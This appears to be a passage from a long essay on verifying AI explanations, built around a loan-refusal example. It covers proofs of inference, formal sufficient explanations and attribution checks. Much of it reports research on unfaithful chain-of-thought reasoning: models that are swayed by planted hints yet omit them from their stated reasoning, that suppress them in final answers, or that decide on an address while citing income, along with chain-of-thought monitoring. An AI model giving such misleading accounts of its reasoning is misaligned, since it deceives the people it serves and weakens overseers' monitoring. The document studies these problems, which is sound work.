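This works only if the proofs cover the cut-off as well as the score. Tests of consistency also assume a single explanation function *e*, so the explanation software needs its own commitment. People can pool their answers only within one version of the model. A bank that handles 120,000 applications a year and retrains every month has about 10,000 for each version, a quarter of the 40,000 in the earlier example. An auditor could query an old version again if the bank had to keep it, but customers who have only their letters would have to start collecting answers again every month.

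### If someone can test the explanation, who needs it?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that being able to query a model makes its explanations redundant when the provider and the recipient want different things, as a bank and a refused applicant do. An examiner must be able to query the model even to check that an explanation relates to it. With that access, she can investigate the decisions directly, for instance by running test applicants of her own choosing and comparing approval rates between groups. The bank has no interest in giving explanations that point to discrimination, so she does better to ignore the bank's explanations. The researchers give the same advice to an examiner who has the source code and training data. She could rule out crude manipulation and check for internal consistency,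 but she would have no correct explanation to compare the bank's with.

The argument is persuasive for an examiner who wants to know whether a model discriminates. Alice's two queries exposed the role of her address, and she could have made the second without seeing the letter. The results in *XAudit* only partly answer the argument, since the savings disappear once the auditor has to check whether each explanation is true. A proof of correct computation would help by stopping the bank from inventing explanations, though the bank would still choose the method.

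A stronger reply is that tests of the model's decisions don't necessarily show why it refused Alice. An examiner might find that the model treats applicants from her part of the city worse on average, even though it refused Alice because of a missed payment. To find out why it refused her, the examiner would have to vary her application and report what changed the result, and that report would itself be a post-hoc explanation. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but they care that the examiner designs the tests rather than the bank. On that reading, their argument is more about who should produce Alice's explanation than whether she should get one.

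Testing the model's decisions cannot replace checking the bank's letter, because US law requires the stated reasons to be accurate, and a regulator can enforce that rule only by comparing the reasons with the model. If the bank tells Alice that $5,000 more would have been enough, one query can show whether that is true, and a false statement is a problem for the bank whether or not the model discriminates. A bank that expects someone to check therefore has some incentive to be truthful, but it also has a reason to use vague phrases like "income insufficient", which no query can refute.

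Bordt and colleagues leave open how much of what is legally relevant querying a model can establish. Where queries are not enough, an examiner may have to rely on the bank's account of its model, with no independent way to check it.

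## Can a language model's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

Suppose Alice's bank replaces its credit model with a language model that reads her application, decides on the loan and writes the letter. A proof of inference that covers the whole output shows that the registered model wrote every word of the letter, so Alice knows that nobody at the bank edited the reason and no separate program supplied it. But the model could still base its decision on her ZIP code and give her income as the reason.

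### Three kinds of written reasons

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. So what Alice can learn from a written reason depends partly on whether the model wrote it before or after the decision.

If an applicant asks a model why it refused her, the reasons it gives come after the refusal and cannot have contributed to it. The model generates the explanation from her application and its own answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that a model may give a coherent but misleading explanation because it tends to agree with the user. The same question can also produce a different answer and explanation each time, so the paper advises against judging a model's explanations by a single run.

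Developers now train many models, known as reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The model reads this text as it writes, so the text can affect the decision, much as notes on paper help a person with long division. But Alice's application is still in the prompt, and the model can also base its answer directly on that.

Many providers hide the chain of thought and show users a summary. The summary can mislead them by distorting an accurate chain of thought or by faithfully condensing one that is wrong about the model. The secret word sets of Zhang, Sun and colleagues can help show which model wrote a summary, but not whether the summary is true.

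People who use a leading developer's chatbot normally see the answer, any reasons they ask for, and often a summary of the chain of thought, but not the full text. Alice sees only what the bank puts in her letter. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write that developers hold back the full chain of thought because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Some developers have shared raw chains of thought, under agreed terms, with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full chain of thought.

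### Planting a hint

The best-known test of a chain of thought works like this:

1. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. The researcher asks again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced the model.
4. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint, and works out how often it does so across all the influenced answers.

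The method is like comparing two loan applications that differ only in their address. The researcher introduces one cause of the answer and can then look for it in the model's account.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts how the method developed. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding biases to prompts, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

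Young then tried similar hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint always pointed to a wrong option, chosen at random. One hint only moved that option to the top of the list, and it changed few answers. The other five put the hint into words, and with these the models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or about a third.

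Young used two methods to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three language models judged the texts that contained none.

| What the hint claimed | Answers that switched to it | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
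|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

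The gap for the professor's opinion shows how much the measured rate depends on the definition of acknowledgment. A chain of thought passes the keyword search if it mentions the professor, even if it then describes the same answer as reached independently. It can still fail when a judge is asked whether the text relied on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 98.9% of its hints by one method and 68.3% by the other.

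The rates also varied widely between models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure that Chen and colleagues had reported for it. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judges used different criteria. Quoting any of these figures as the rate at which language models give false reasons would therefore be a mistake.

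Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. Young asked each question once without a hint, at the setting that makes answers most repeatable, but hosted models can still vary a little. A model that randomly switches from the right answer to a wrong one has a one in three chance of picking the hinted option, and would then have to acknowledge a hint that had no effect to pass the test.

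Someone who read only the final answers would have missed most of what the chains of thought disclosed about the hint. Young searched both for words connected with the hint and found them, on average, in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young interprets the difference as systematic suppression, but the prompts may be a simpler explanation for part of it, since they told the models to select exactly one option and did not ask for reasons.

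### What does an omission prove?

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models significantly more often mention the cues that influence their answers than non-reasoning models do, across different types of cue. Reasoning models still leave many of these cues out, and researchers disagree about what the omissions mean.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A language model spreads its computation over a large network, so any account of it as a sequence of steps must leave something out. They compared the hint test with other measures of faithfulness on multi-step questions and found that, for some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by the other measures. They also report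 that models mentioned the hint much more often when given a larger reasoning budget, which suggests that some omissions come from limited space.

Their distinction is fair to the model, but how much it helps a user depends on why she needs the explanation. Someone checking a proof wants the steps to be right, and may not care that a professor's opinion also nudged the model towards the result. But a letter that truthfully mentions Alice's income and leaves out her ZIP code would also count as merely incomplete, and that letter would be little help to her if she wanted to contest the refusal.

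Many researchers already rely on chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this practice, examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them treated the method as a way to make a model interpretable. Of the 42 medical papers, 16 did so.

### Does the answer depend on the text?

Researchers can also change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tried four changes: cutting the text short and asking for the answer immediately, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there, rewording the beginning, and replacing the whole text with dots.

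The models' answers depended on their written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. According to a summary of the work, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, they depended on it most on two sets of reasoning problems and least on two tests of general knowledge, where the reasoning looked more like a justification added to an answer the model already had. Dots in place of the reasoning did not help the models as real text did, so the benefit came from the content, not just the extra computing time. On most tasks, larger models depended on their written reasoning less than smaller ones.

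A chain of thought can describe a model's reasoning accurately even if the answer doesn't depend on it. A model that can add 17 and 5 without writing anything will answer 22 even if its working is deleted, and the working may still be an accurate description of what it did. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested for this dependence on 100 school maths problems, counting a chain of thought as faithful if the model gave a different answer when told to reply with only a number. GPT-5.2 scored 54%, DeepSeek-V3.2 44%, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Flash 26%. When Mehta collected five chains of thought per problem instead of one, Claude's score rose to 89%. Sampling the same model more often shouldn't change its average that much, so the test was probably measuring something besides reliance on the text.

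A toy experiment shows what it means for a model to follow its own text. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small language models on arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Given 2 × 9 − 19, the model should write 18 − 19 and then the answer, 96. If the researchers change the 18 to 40 before the model answers, a model that works from its text will answer 21, while one that works directly from the question will still answer 96. Without this change, both write the same correct steps, so nobody could tell them apart by reading the text.

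The models learned to follow the written steps when few of the steps in the training data contained errors. Once the error rate passed a threshold, they learned to skip the steps and use the original question, which had become the better guide to the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong think the models followed the steps at low error rates because a rule with one operation is simpler to learn than a rule with two. These models had only three layers, so the specific thresholds don't carry over to commercial systems.

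Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn the idea into three conditions. *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer:

- **Sufficiency:** the text settles the answer. In symbols, *H(A | C)* is low, where *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer for someone who has read the text. If the text leaves approval and refusal equally likely, *H* is 1 bit, and if it makes refusal 99% likely, *H* is about 0.08 bits.
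- **Completeness:** once the text is known, the prompt says almost nothing more about the answer, so *I(P; A | C)* is close to zero. If this fails, some information has gone from the prompt to the answer without passing through the text.
- **Necessity:** changing the text changes the answer.

A model's explanation can be sufficient without being necessary. If the model refused Alice because of her address and then wrote a convincing paragraph about her income, the paragraph is sufficient because a reader would predict the refusal from it. But it isn't necessary, because the model would have refused her anyway.

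To test for a shortcut, Jia and colleagues prevent the model from looking back at the prompt when it produces the answer, so that only the text can guide it. Suppose the model refuses Alice with 95% probability when it can use both, but with only 60% probability when it has the text alone. Something in her application that the text doesn't contain must be pushing towards refusal. They express the gap as a divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

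0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.40) ≈ 0.48 bits

If the text contained everything relevant, this number would be close to zero. The opposite test hides the text and keeps the prompt, and a large change in the answer suggests that the text was needed. Jia and colleagues also measure how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each part of the input.

An evaluation of the measures compared two open models on science questions with hints. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so in 54.3%. The measure of remaining uncertainty and the ones based on tiny changes ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as expected, but the test that hides the text ranked the models in the opposite order. This is weak evidence even for the measures that succeeded, because a random ranking of two models would be right half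 the time, and the expected ranking itself came from a hint test.

The completeness condition can also fail for harmless reasons. A model that works out that the capital of Australia is Canberra still has to look at the prompt to see whether Canberra is option B or option D. An auditor would have to find out what information bypassed the text before concluding that the text had concealed anything. These tests require control over what the model can look at, or access to its weights, so the bank and an auditor it cooperates with can run them, but Alice can't.

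In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) test whether each step in a chain of thought depends on the earlier steps it logically needs. A language model marks the needed steps, and the researchers measure how much the model that wrote the chain of thought depends on them and how much on other parts of its earlier text. The unfaithfulness score is the share that comes from those other parts. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, it averaged between 18% and 26% on three sets of maths and general-knowledge questions. When the researchers gave the model an answer that its chain of thought did not disclose, the score for the final step rose, for example from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of maths problems.

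They also found that neither the score for the whole text nor the score for the final step was consistently related to whether the answer was right. A user who knows that an answer is correct therefore still can't infer much about whether the reasoning beside it is faithful. The final step tended to be less faithful when the model was less certain of its answer. The study covered open models of up to 30 billion parameters, and its results depend on how well another language model maps the logic. The score also treats the prompt as given and measures only how the steps depend on one another, so it isn't designed to find a detail in Alice's application that the text never mentions.

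### When a model has to write to reach the answer

The usual hints are easy to use. A model told that a professor favours C can choose C without writing out any reasoning, so there is little reason to expect its text to mention the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines what happens when the hint takes some reasoning to work out.

METR collected difficult maths problems with whole-number answers and kept those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. It then added a clue to the answer. If the model gave the right number, it had almost certainly used the clue, since a lucky guess was far less likely than on a multiple-choice question with four options. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One puzzle, disguised as a programmer's note, gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.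 METR estimated each model's confidence in a clue's solution when the model could not write out any reasoning, and counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought if that confidence was 1% or less.

METR used two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires the chain of thought to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one requires only that it show every major step of the reasoning. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a chain of thought that multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 to get 23, but attributes the idea to a dream, fails the strict standard and passes the relaxed one.

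Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B often failed the strict standard, even with complex clues. But when the models needed a chain of thought to use a clue, that chain of thought nearly always showed how they had used it. Among 21,272 such runs, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

Even an unfaithful chain of thought could reveal that a model had used the clue. METR showed another model, OpenAI's o3, the maths problem and the chain of thought but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had solved the problem itself. o3 identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that the models could use without writing out their reasoning.

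This is strong evidence against dismissing chains of thought for failing hint tests. An inspector can learn a lot from a text even when it leaves out or misstates a cause. How much such detection would help in practice depends partly on how common the behaviour is. If one run in a hundred used a clue, METR's detector would raise almost four false alarms for every correct one, so somebody would have to check its alarms.

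METR also wrote a special prompt to get the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time with ordinary prompts. METR concedes that the special prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often than usual. Newer models may also behave differently. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than that of its earlier models.

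Alice's situation lacks the features that made METR's task tractable. A model can apply a rule such as "be stricter with applicants from this ZIP code" without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about it. The difficulty of the maths probably also helped the detector, because text that reaches the right number without a valid solution looks suspicious, while a paragraph that refuses a loan because of a low income looks complete. The evidence is therefore more reassuring about long calculations and plans than about simple prejudices, which are often what a refused applicant has most reason to worry about.

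### What can a hint test show about ordinary use?

A hint test measures how often a text mentions an influence, given that the influence was there. To know how often ordinary explanations leave out an influence of that kind, a user would also need to know how common such influences are. If they affect a share *s* of decisions and the text mentions them with probability *m*, the share of decisions with an unmentioned influence is

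*s* × (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 70%, close to Young's overall figure, this comes to 1.5% when such influences affect one decision in 20, and 15% when they affect half. The test estimates *m* but not *s*, which depends on what real prompts contain.

Even *m* may differ for real influences. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A planted remark about a stolen answer key is also much more conspicuous than a ZIP code on an application form, where readers expect one. However, Young reports that *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings, without planted hints.

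Researchers can test a model's explanation by comparing it with the model's later behaviour. For example, they can ask for a counterfactual explanation, a version of the input that would change the model's answer, and then submit that version in a fresh conversation to see whether the answer changes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this kind. The results depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and the paper concluded that users cannot generally trust such explanations. It gave no reason to trust freely worded explanations more, since nobody can check them in the same way.

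Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion when they tested whether a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour. They had other language models make the predictions, first without the explanations and then with them. Every model they tested gave explanations that improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, which would, for example, raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to about 80%. They drew the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for the user.

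These two results are compatible because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still be wrong in a particular case. Even with the best explanations, about two thirds of the original errors remained. The average is useful to a company choosing between models, but Alice has only one letter, and the average gives her some reason to take it seriously but not enough to spend a year working towards $45,000. She couldn't look up her model's record either, because none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, as Davies and Bearman found when they examined the companies' reports.

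An auditor could adapt the hint test to the bank by using Alice's address as the influence. The auditor would submit her application many times, half with her own address and half with one across the river, and check whether the letters mentioned the address. Suppose the registered model refused her in 45 of 50 runs with her own address and in 20 of 50 with the other, and all the letters cited only income. The address would then clearly have raised her chance of refusal, and the letters would have omitted it. The auditor still couldn't say that the address had decided her case, because the model also refused the same application 20 times with the other address.

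## What would a guarantee of faithfulness require?

A guarantee would have to cover the letter Alice received, not just the model's average record. The bank could not guarantee a phrase as vague as "income insufficient".

### Six requirements

A guarantee that Alice could rely on would need to meet these conditions:

1. The claim is precise enough to be true or false of the model. "With an income of $45,000 and everything else unchanged, you would have been approved" passes. "Income was the main reason" does not pass until the bank says how it measures importance. If the model samples its answers, as language models do, the claim has to be about probabilities.
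2. The bank states which inputs the claim covers and how many exceptions it allows. Any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong about some inputs, so Alice needs to know where it holds and how often it may fail.
3. The bank fixes its method, and its rule for choosing among results, before it sees her application. Otherwise it can pick the most convenient of several true answers.
4. A check ties the claim to the committed model. A proof about the score alone leaves the bank free to describe some other model.
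5. The guarantee covers the whole deployed system. If a filter rejects certain ZIP codes before the model runs, a perfect explanation of the model gives those applicants the wrong reason.
6. The bank states what the explanation leaves out. A true sentence about income can still hide the effect of an address.

Researchers have developed several approaches that meet some of these conditions.

### Claims that a query can settle

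*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim directly model-verifiable if running the model on some specific input determines whether the claim is true. The sentence about $45,000 is such a claim.

The bank could guarantee such a sentence with the tools it already uses for Alice's score, by producing one more proof of inference for the same commitment *c*, with $45,000 in place of $40,000. Alice's phone could check that proof as quickly as the first, without the weights. The registered model refuses her at $45,000, so the bank could not produce a valid proof for the false sentence.

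It is harder to guarantee that $5,000 is the smallest raise that would work. If applicants give their income in whole dollars, the bank would have to prove that each of the 4,999 smaller raises would still lead to a refusal. If it instead proved that a higher income never lowers the score, a single refusal at $44,999 would be enough.

Kim and colleagues built a system called FAX that uses queries to check explanations before a user sees them. A language model first drafts an explanation of another model's decision, using tools such as SHAP. It then splits the draft into separate claims and plans up to three tests for each uncertain one. Some tests edit the input and rerun the explained model, while others search for a counterfactual and run that model to confirm it. The language model removes or rewrites claims that fail and omits or hedges those that the tests leave open.

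The main trial used Crafter, an open-world game, and three artificial players trained to have different habits, such as seeking diamonds or leaving monsters alone. Suppose a draft explanation includes the claim that a player made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritizing iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails.

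The researchers scored each explanation by having a language model use it to predict what the player would do in five edited scenes, then running the player to check the predictions. Across 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions from FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative and 17% for the same system without the tests. When the model writing the explanation only reflected on its draft in general terms, 18% were correct. The explanations written without the tests led to few correct predictions even though they scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.90 for informativeness.

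FAX did less well on the kind of tabular data lenders use. On three datasets where guessing would score about 0.5, it averaged 0.70, while a language model with no access to the explained model averaged 0.74. On German Credit the scores were 0.63 and 0.74. The language model could apparently guess from general knowledge how such models behave. Kim and colleagues then retrained each model without its most important feature. FAX's average stayed about the same, at 0.71, while the language model's fell, though the paper gives its new average as both 0.68 and 0.60. With only 12 questions per dataset, these results are tentative.

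The testing raised the number of tokens used per question from 14,900 to 38,700. It also requires editable inputs and access to the model.

FAX can guarantee only the result of each query. The sentence about the pickaxe goes beyond that result, because the player might have acted differently without the iron for a reason unrelated to priorities. Kim and colleagues warn that "verified" does not mean correct in general. The language model also selects which claims to make, so an explanation of Alice's refusal could pass every test without mentioning her address.

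### Three hundred tests without an exception

Suppose Alice's letter reads, "Your income and card debt are enough for a refusal, whatever else is in your application." Approval of any application with the same income and card debt would disprove this claim. One refusal isn't enough to prove it, and there are far too many such applications to try them all.

The bank can instead test a random sample. It keeps Alice's income and debt, draws the other entries at random, and runs the model on each application. If the model would approve a share *p* of such applications, the chance that *n* tests find no approval is

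(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

With a *p* of 1% and 300 tests, that chance is 4.9%. If 300 tests find no exception, Alice can be 95% confident that exceptions make up no more than about 1% of such applications. If 3,000 tests find none, the limit falls to about 0.1%. Both test counts are far below the 18,400 queries needed to estimate an exception rate to within one percentage point, because the bank only has to rule out a rate above the limit.

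The limit applies only to the distribution that the bank sampled from. The sentence in Alice's letter is false because the registered model would approve her if she lived across the river. If half of the sampled addresses are across the river, the first few tests will almost certainly reveal the error. If only one in 200 is, 300 tests will miss it 22% of the time. If the bank samples only from Alice's side, no number of tests will reveal it. The bank could also draw each entry independently and produce people who do not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A low exception rate among them is weak evidence about real applicants.

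The guarantee must also stop the bank from repeating the test until it passes. If the true exception rate is 1%, a bank that draws 20 samples of 300 cases has a 63% chance of getting at least one with no exceptions. Alice can supply a random number that fixes the sample, as in ExpProof, and the bank can prove each refusal against its commitment. The bank would also have to register the distribution and the wording of the claim beforehand. Otherwise, it could test 20 different sentences and send her whichever passed.

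Alice could check a certificate like this without the weights. For a small credit model, 300 proofs of inference are practical, and 3,000 would take roughly ten times as long. Sampling needs only inputs and outputs, so it can also test a whole system, including the cut-off, the filters and any hidden instructions, if the proofs cover them too.

### Proofs that cover every case

An exception rate of 1% may be too high if the exceptions all belong to one group. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin diseases. If an explanation says that the diagnosis depends only on the patient's lesions, but patients with similar lesions and different skin tones get different diagnoses, the explanation is wrong and may hide a bias. Wu, Wu and Barrett object that methods such as Anchors give no formal guarantee against this.

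Marques-Silva and other researchers in formal explainable AI therefore look for explanations that a computer can prove. They want a set of features *A* that is sufficient for the decision, so that every application *x′* in a stated range *R* gets the same answer as Alice's application *x* if the two agree on *A*:

for all *x′* in *R*: if *x′* and *x* agree on *A*, then *f(x′)* = *f(x)*

The set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. All the features together are trivially sufficient, so a sufficient set is useful only if it is small.

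If *R* includes every income and address, the only minimal reason for Alice's refusal is her income together with her address. The model always refuses when both stay the same. Neither is sufficient alone, because the model would approve her with the same income across the river, or at the same address with an income of $95,000. So a bank that had to prove its reason sufficient would have to include her ZIP code.

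But the result depends on the range of changes considered. Wu and colleagues let each feature change by at most a chosen amount *ε*, because they think proofs covering unlimited changes may be too coarse to be useful. If the bank considers only incomes within $5,000 of Alice's, her address alone is sufficient, since nobody on her side qualifies at those incomes. If it also considers only addresses on her side, no permitted change affects the decision, so the explanation lists no features. Unlike LIME's sampling settings, the range is part of the claim, so Alice could see what the bank had excluded.

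VeriX finds a minimal set by testing the features one at a time. It lets the current feature vary, along with every feature it has already found irrelevant, and uses a solver to check whether any permitted combination of values would change the decision. If the solver proves that none would, the feature is irrelevant. If the solver finds one, VeriX adds the feature to the explanation, and that combination is a counterfactual.

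The order in which VeriX checks the features can change the explanation. Suppose the model also refuses anyone who has missed three payments, and that Alice's neighbour, who earns the same as she does, has missed three. If VeriX checks his address and income first, it finds that both can vary freely because the missed payments are enough for a refusal, so his explanation is "three missed payments". If it checks the missed payments first, it finds that they can vary because his income and address are enough, so his explanation is "income and address". Both sets are minimal and both proofs are valid. A bank that controls the order could therefore keep ZIP codes out of many of its letters, unless it also had to report whether any other set of features was sufficient.

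The main obstacle is computing time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that the solver's queries are NP-complete, so no known algorithm answers all of them quickly as networks grow. The paper's method explains a simplified network instead, built so that any sufficient set for it is also sufficient for the original. The set may contain more features than the original network needs.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that minimal explanations are difficult to compute for networks with more than tens of nonlinear units or with many inputs. The credit networks in the ExpProof trial had 32 such units and at most 23 features, so a lender with a model of that size might well be able to use these methods.

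On larger networks, solvers often run out of time before they can determine whether a feature is relevant. The usual procedure then adds the feature to the explanation, which stays sufficient but can grow too large to be useful. De Palma and colleagues instead sort features into three groups: those the solver has proved irrelevant, those for which it has found a change that alters the decision, and those it could not resolve. They applied this method to a handwritten-digit recognition network with about 230,000 nonlinear units. A lender could report its results this way, so an applicant would know whether the solver had found an effect of her address or had run out of time.

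*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by calculating bounds on the network's output, which make it possible to rule out many features at once. On a small digit-recognition network, an earlier system, VeriX+, took 57 seconds and returned 160 of the 784 pixels on average. With FAME, it took 34 seconds and returned 114. The paper also applies FAME to a network with seven main layers that classifies small colour photographs. All these networks are tiny compared with a commercial language model, and a list of 114 pixels is hard to read even when a solver has proved it sufficient.

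A lender can also prove that certain changes would not have helped. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) choose an alternative answer, rank the features by how strongly they push the model towards it, and find how many of the top ones can change by up to *ε* without making the model prefer that answer. Their main example is a stop sign that a car must not mistake for a 60 kph sign. A lender using this method might tell Alice, "Even if your income had been up to $10,000 higher and your card balances up to $2,000 lower, you would have been refused." This would spare her from working a year of overtime just to raise her income by that much, but it would not tell her that her address mattered.

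In all this work, whoever runs the solver has the model's weights. An auditor with them could repeat the calculation, but Alice could not. The bank might be able to give a zero-knowledge proof that the calculation was valid. This may be feasible for a small credit model, because FAME's bounds consist largely of matrix arithmetic, which suits such proofs. Without one, Alice and other applicants can only look for exceptions within the stated range.

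### Attributions that are nearly as accurate as possible

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) sets out a way to check the accuracy of attributions without recalculating them. The paper is mainly about training data. A data attribution gives each training example a number, and a weighted sum of those numbers predicts what the model would output if trained on only some of the examples.

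An outsider could train models on random subsets of the data and measure the average squared error of the attribution's predictions. But the outsider can't tell from the error alone whether the attribution is good. An error of 0.22 might be the best that any attribution could achieve, or another attribution might reduce it to 0.022. This matters if, for example, a developer pays people according to how much their data contributed. The developer could halve every attribution score to save half the money, and the error might still look acceptable.

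Karchmer and colleagues therefore have the outsider check the gap between the attribution's error and the lowest error that any attribution of the same form could have. The gap must be no larger than a chosen *ε*:

1. The outsider sends the developer a list of random subsets, with a random seed for each. Leaving out constants, the list has about 1/*ε*³ entries.
2. The developer trains a model on each subset and returns the models together with its attribution.
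3. The outsider secretly picks about 1/*ε*² of the subsets, retrains those models, and stops if any of them differs from the developer's.
4. The outsider uses the developer's models to estimate the lowest possible error, and trains about 1/*ε*² more to measure the attribution's actual error. If the two are too far apart, the outsider rejects the attribution.

In the fourth step, the outsider compares the outputs of models trained on overlapping subsets of the training data. This shows how much of the behaviour comes from examples acting in combination, which no sum of separate contributions can capture. The outsider doesn't need to find the best attribution to do this.

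If the gap is larger than *ε*, the outsider will very probably reject the attribution, however much computing power the developer has. The outsider's work does not grow with the number of training examples. With an *ε* of 0.1, the outsider would need on the order of 100 retrainings and the developer on the order of 1,000. These results are theoretical, with no experiments, and even 100 retrainings of a large model would be expensive. The outsider also needs the training data, so a customer could not carry out the check, though a well-equipped laboratory might.

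The same mathematics also applies to attributions to a model's components, such as the attention heads in a language model. Each trial runs the model with some components held constant, so nobody has to retrain it. Since the method works for any weighted sum of on-off choices, an auditor could probably adapt it to feature attributions like Alice's by replacing some of her entries with those of an approved applicant.

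A small example shows the limits of such a guarantee. Suppose the approved applicant earns $95,000 and lives across the river. The auditor can switch Alice's income, her address, both or neither, and records 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The best attribution starts at 0.25 and adds 0.5 for each switch:

| Entries switched | Model's decision | Attribution's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
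| Income | 1 | 0.75 |
| Address | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

The attribution's prediction is off by 0.25 every time, and no other attribution of this form has a lower average squared error. The auditor would therefore find a gap of zero and accept the attribution, even though it does not tell Alice that either change alone would have been enough. A provider would have to report the remaining error as well as the gap, so that users could see how inaccurate a sum of contributions is.

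### Models that are their own explanation

The bank could avoid most of these difficulties by publishing a simple model. The rule that refused Alice would fit on a scorecard:

- One point for each $1,000 of annual income
- 52 points for an address across the river
- Approval for more than 90 points

Alice gets 40 points. She can work out by hand that a raise to $45,000 would give her 45, and that an address across the river would give her 92 at her present income. The address would therefore add as many points as an extra $52,000 of income. The explanation is faithful by construction because it is the same calculation that produces the decision. She would still need proof that the bank uses this scorecard for everyone and that nothing else in its system affects the outcome.

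Publishing a model lets competitors copy it and applicants tailor their answers to it. A simple model may also predict less accurately when repayment depends on complicated combinations of features. Some models have a simple form but are too large to follow, such as the decision trees with more than 1,000 nodes that Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri audited.

The bank might prefer to keep the scorecard secret and prove only how many points Alice received on each line. The proof would take little computation, and her phone could check it. It would show 40 points for income and 0 for address, but it would not tell her about the 52 points she did not get.

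A language model can provide something similar by writing a program that an ordinary computer runs to make the decision. The small models that Wang, Alazali and Zhong trained could skip their written steps and answer directly from the question, but a computer running a program has to follow it. If the program refuses applicants with incomes below $45,000, that rule is a faithful account of how the refusal came about once the program existed.

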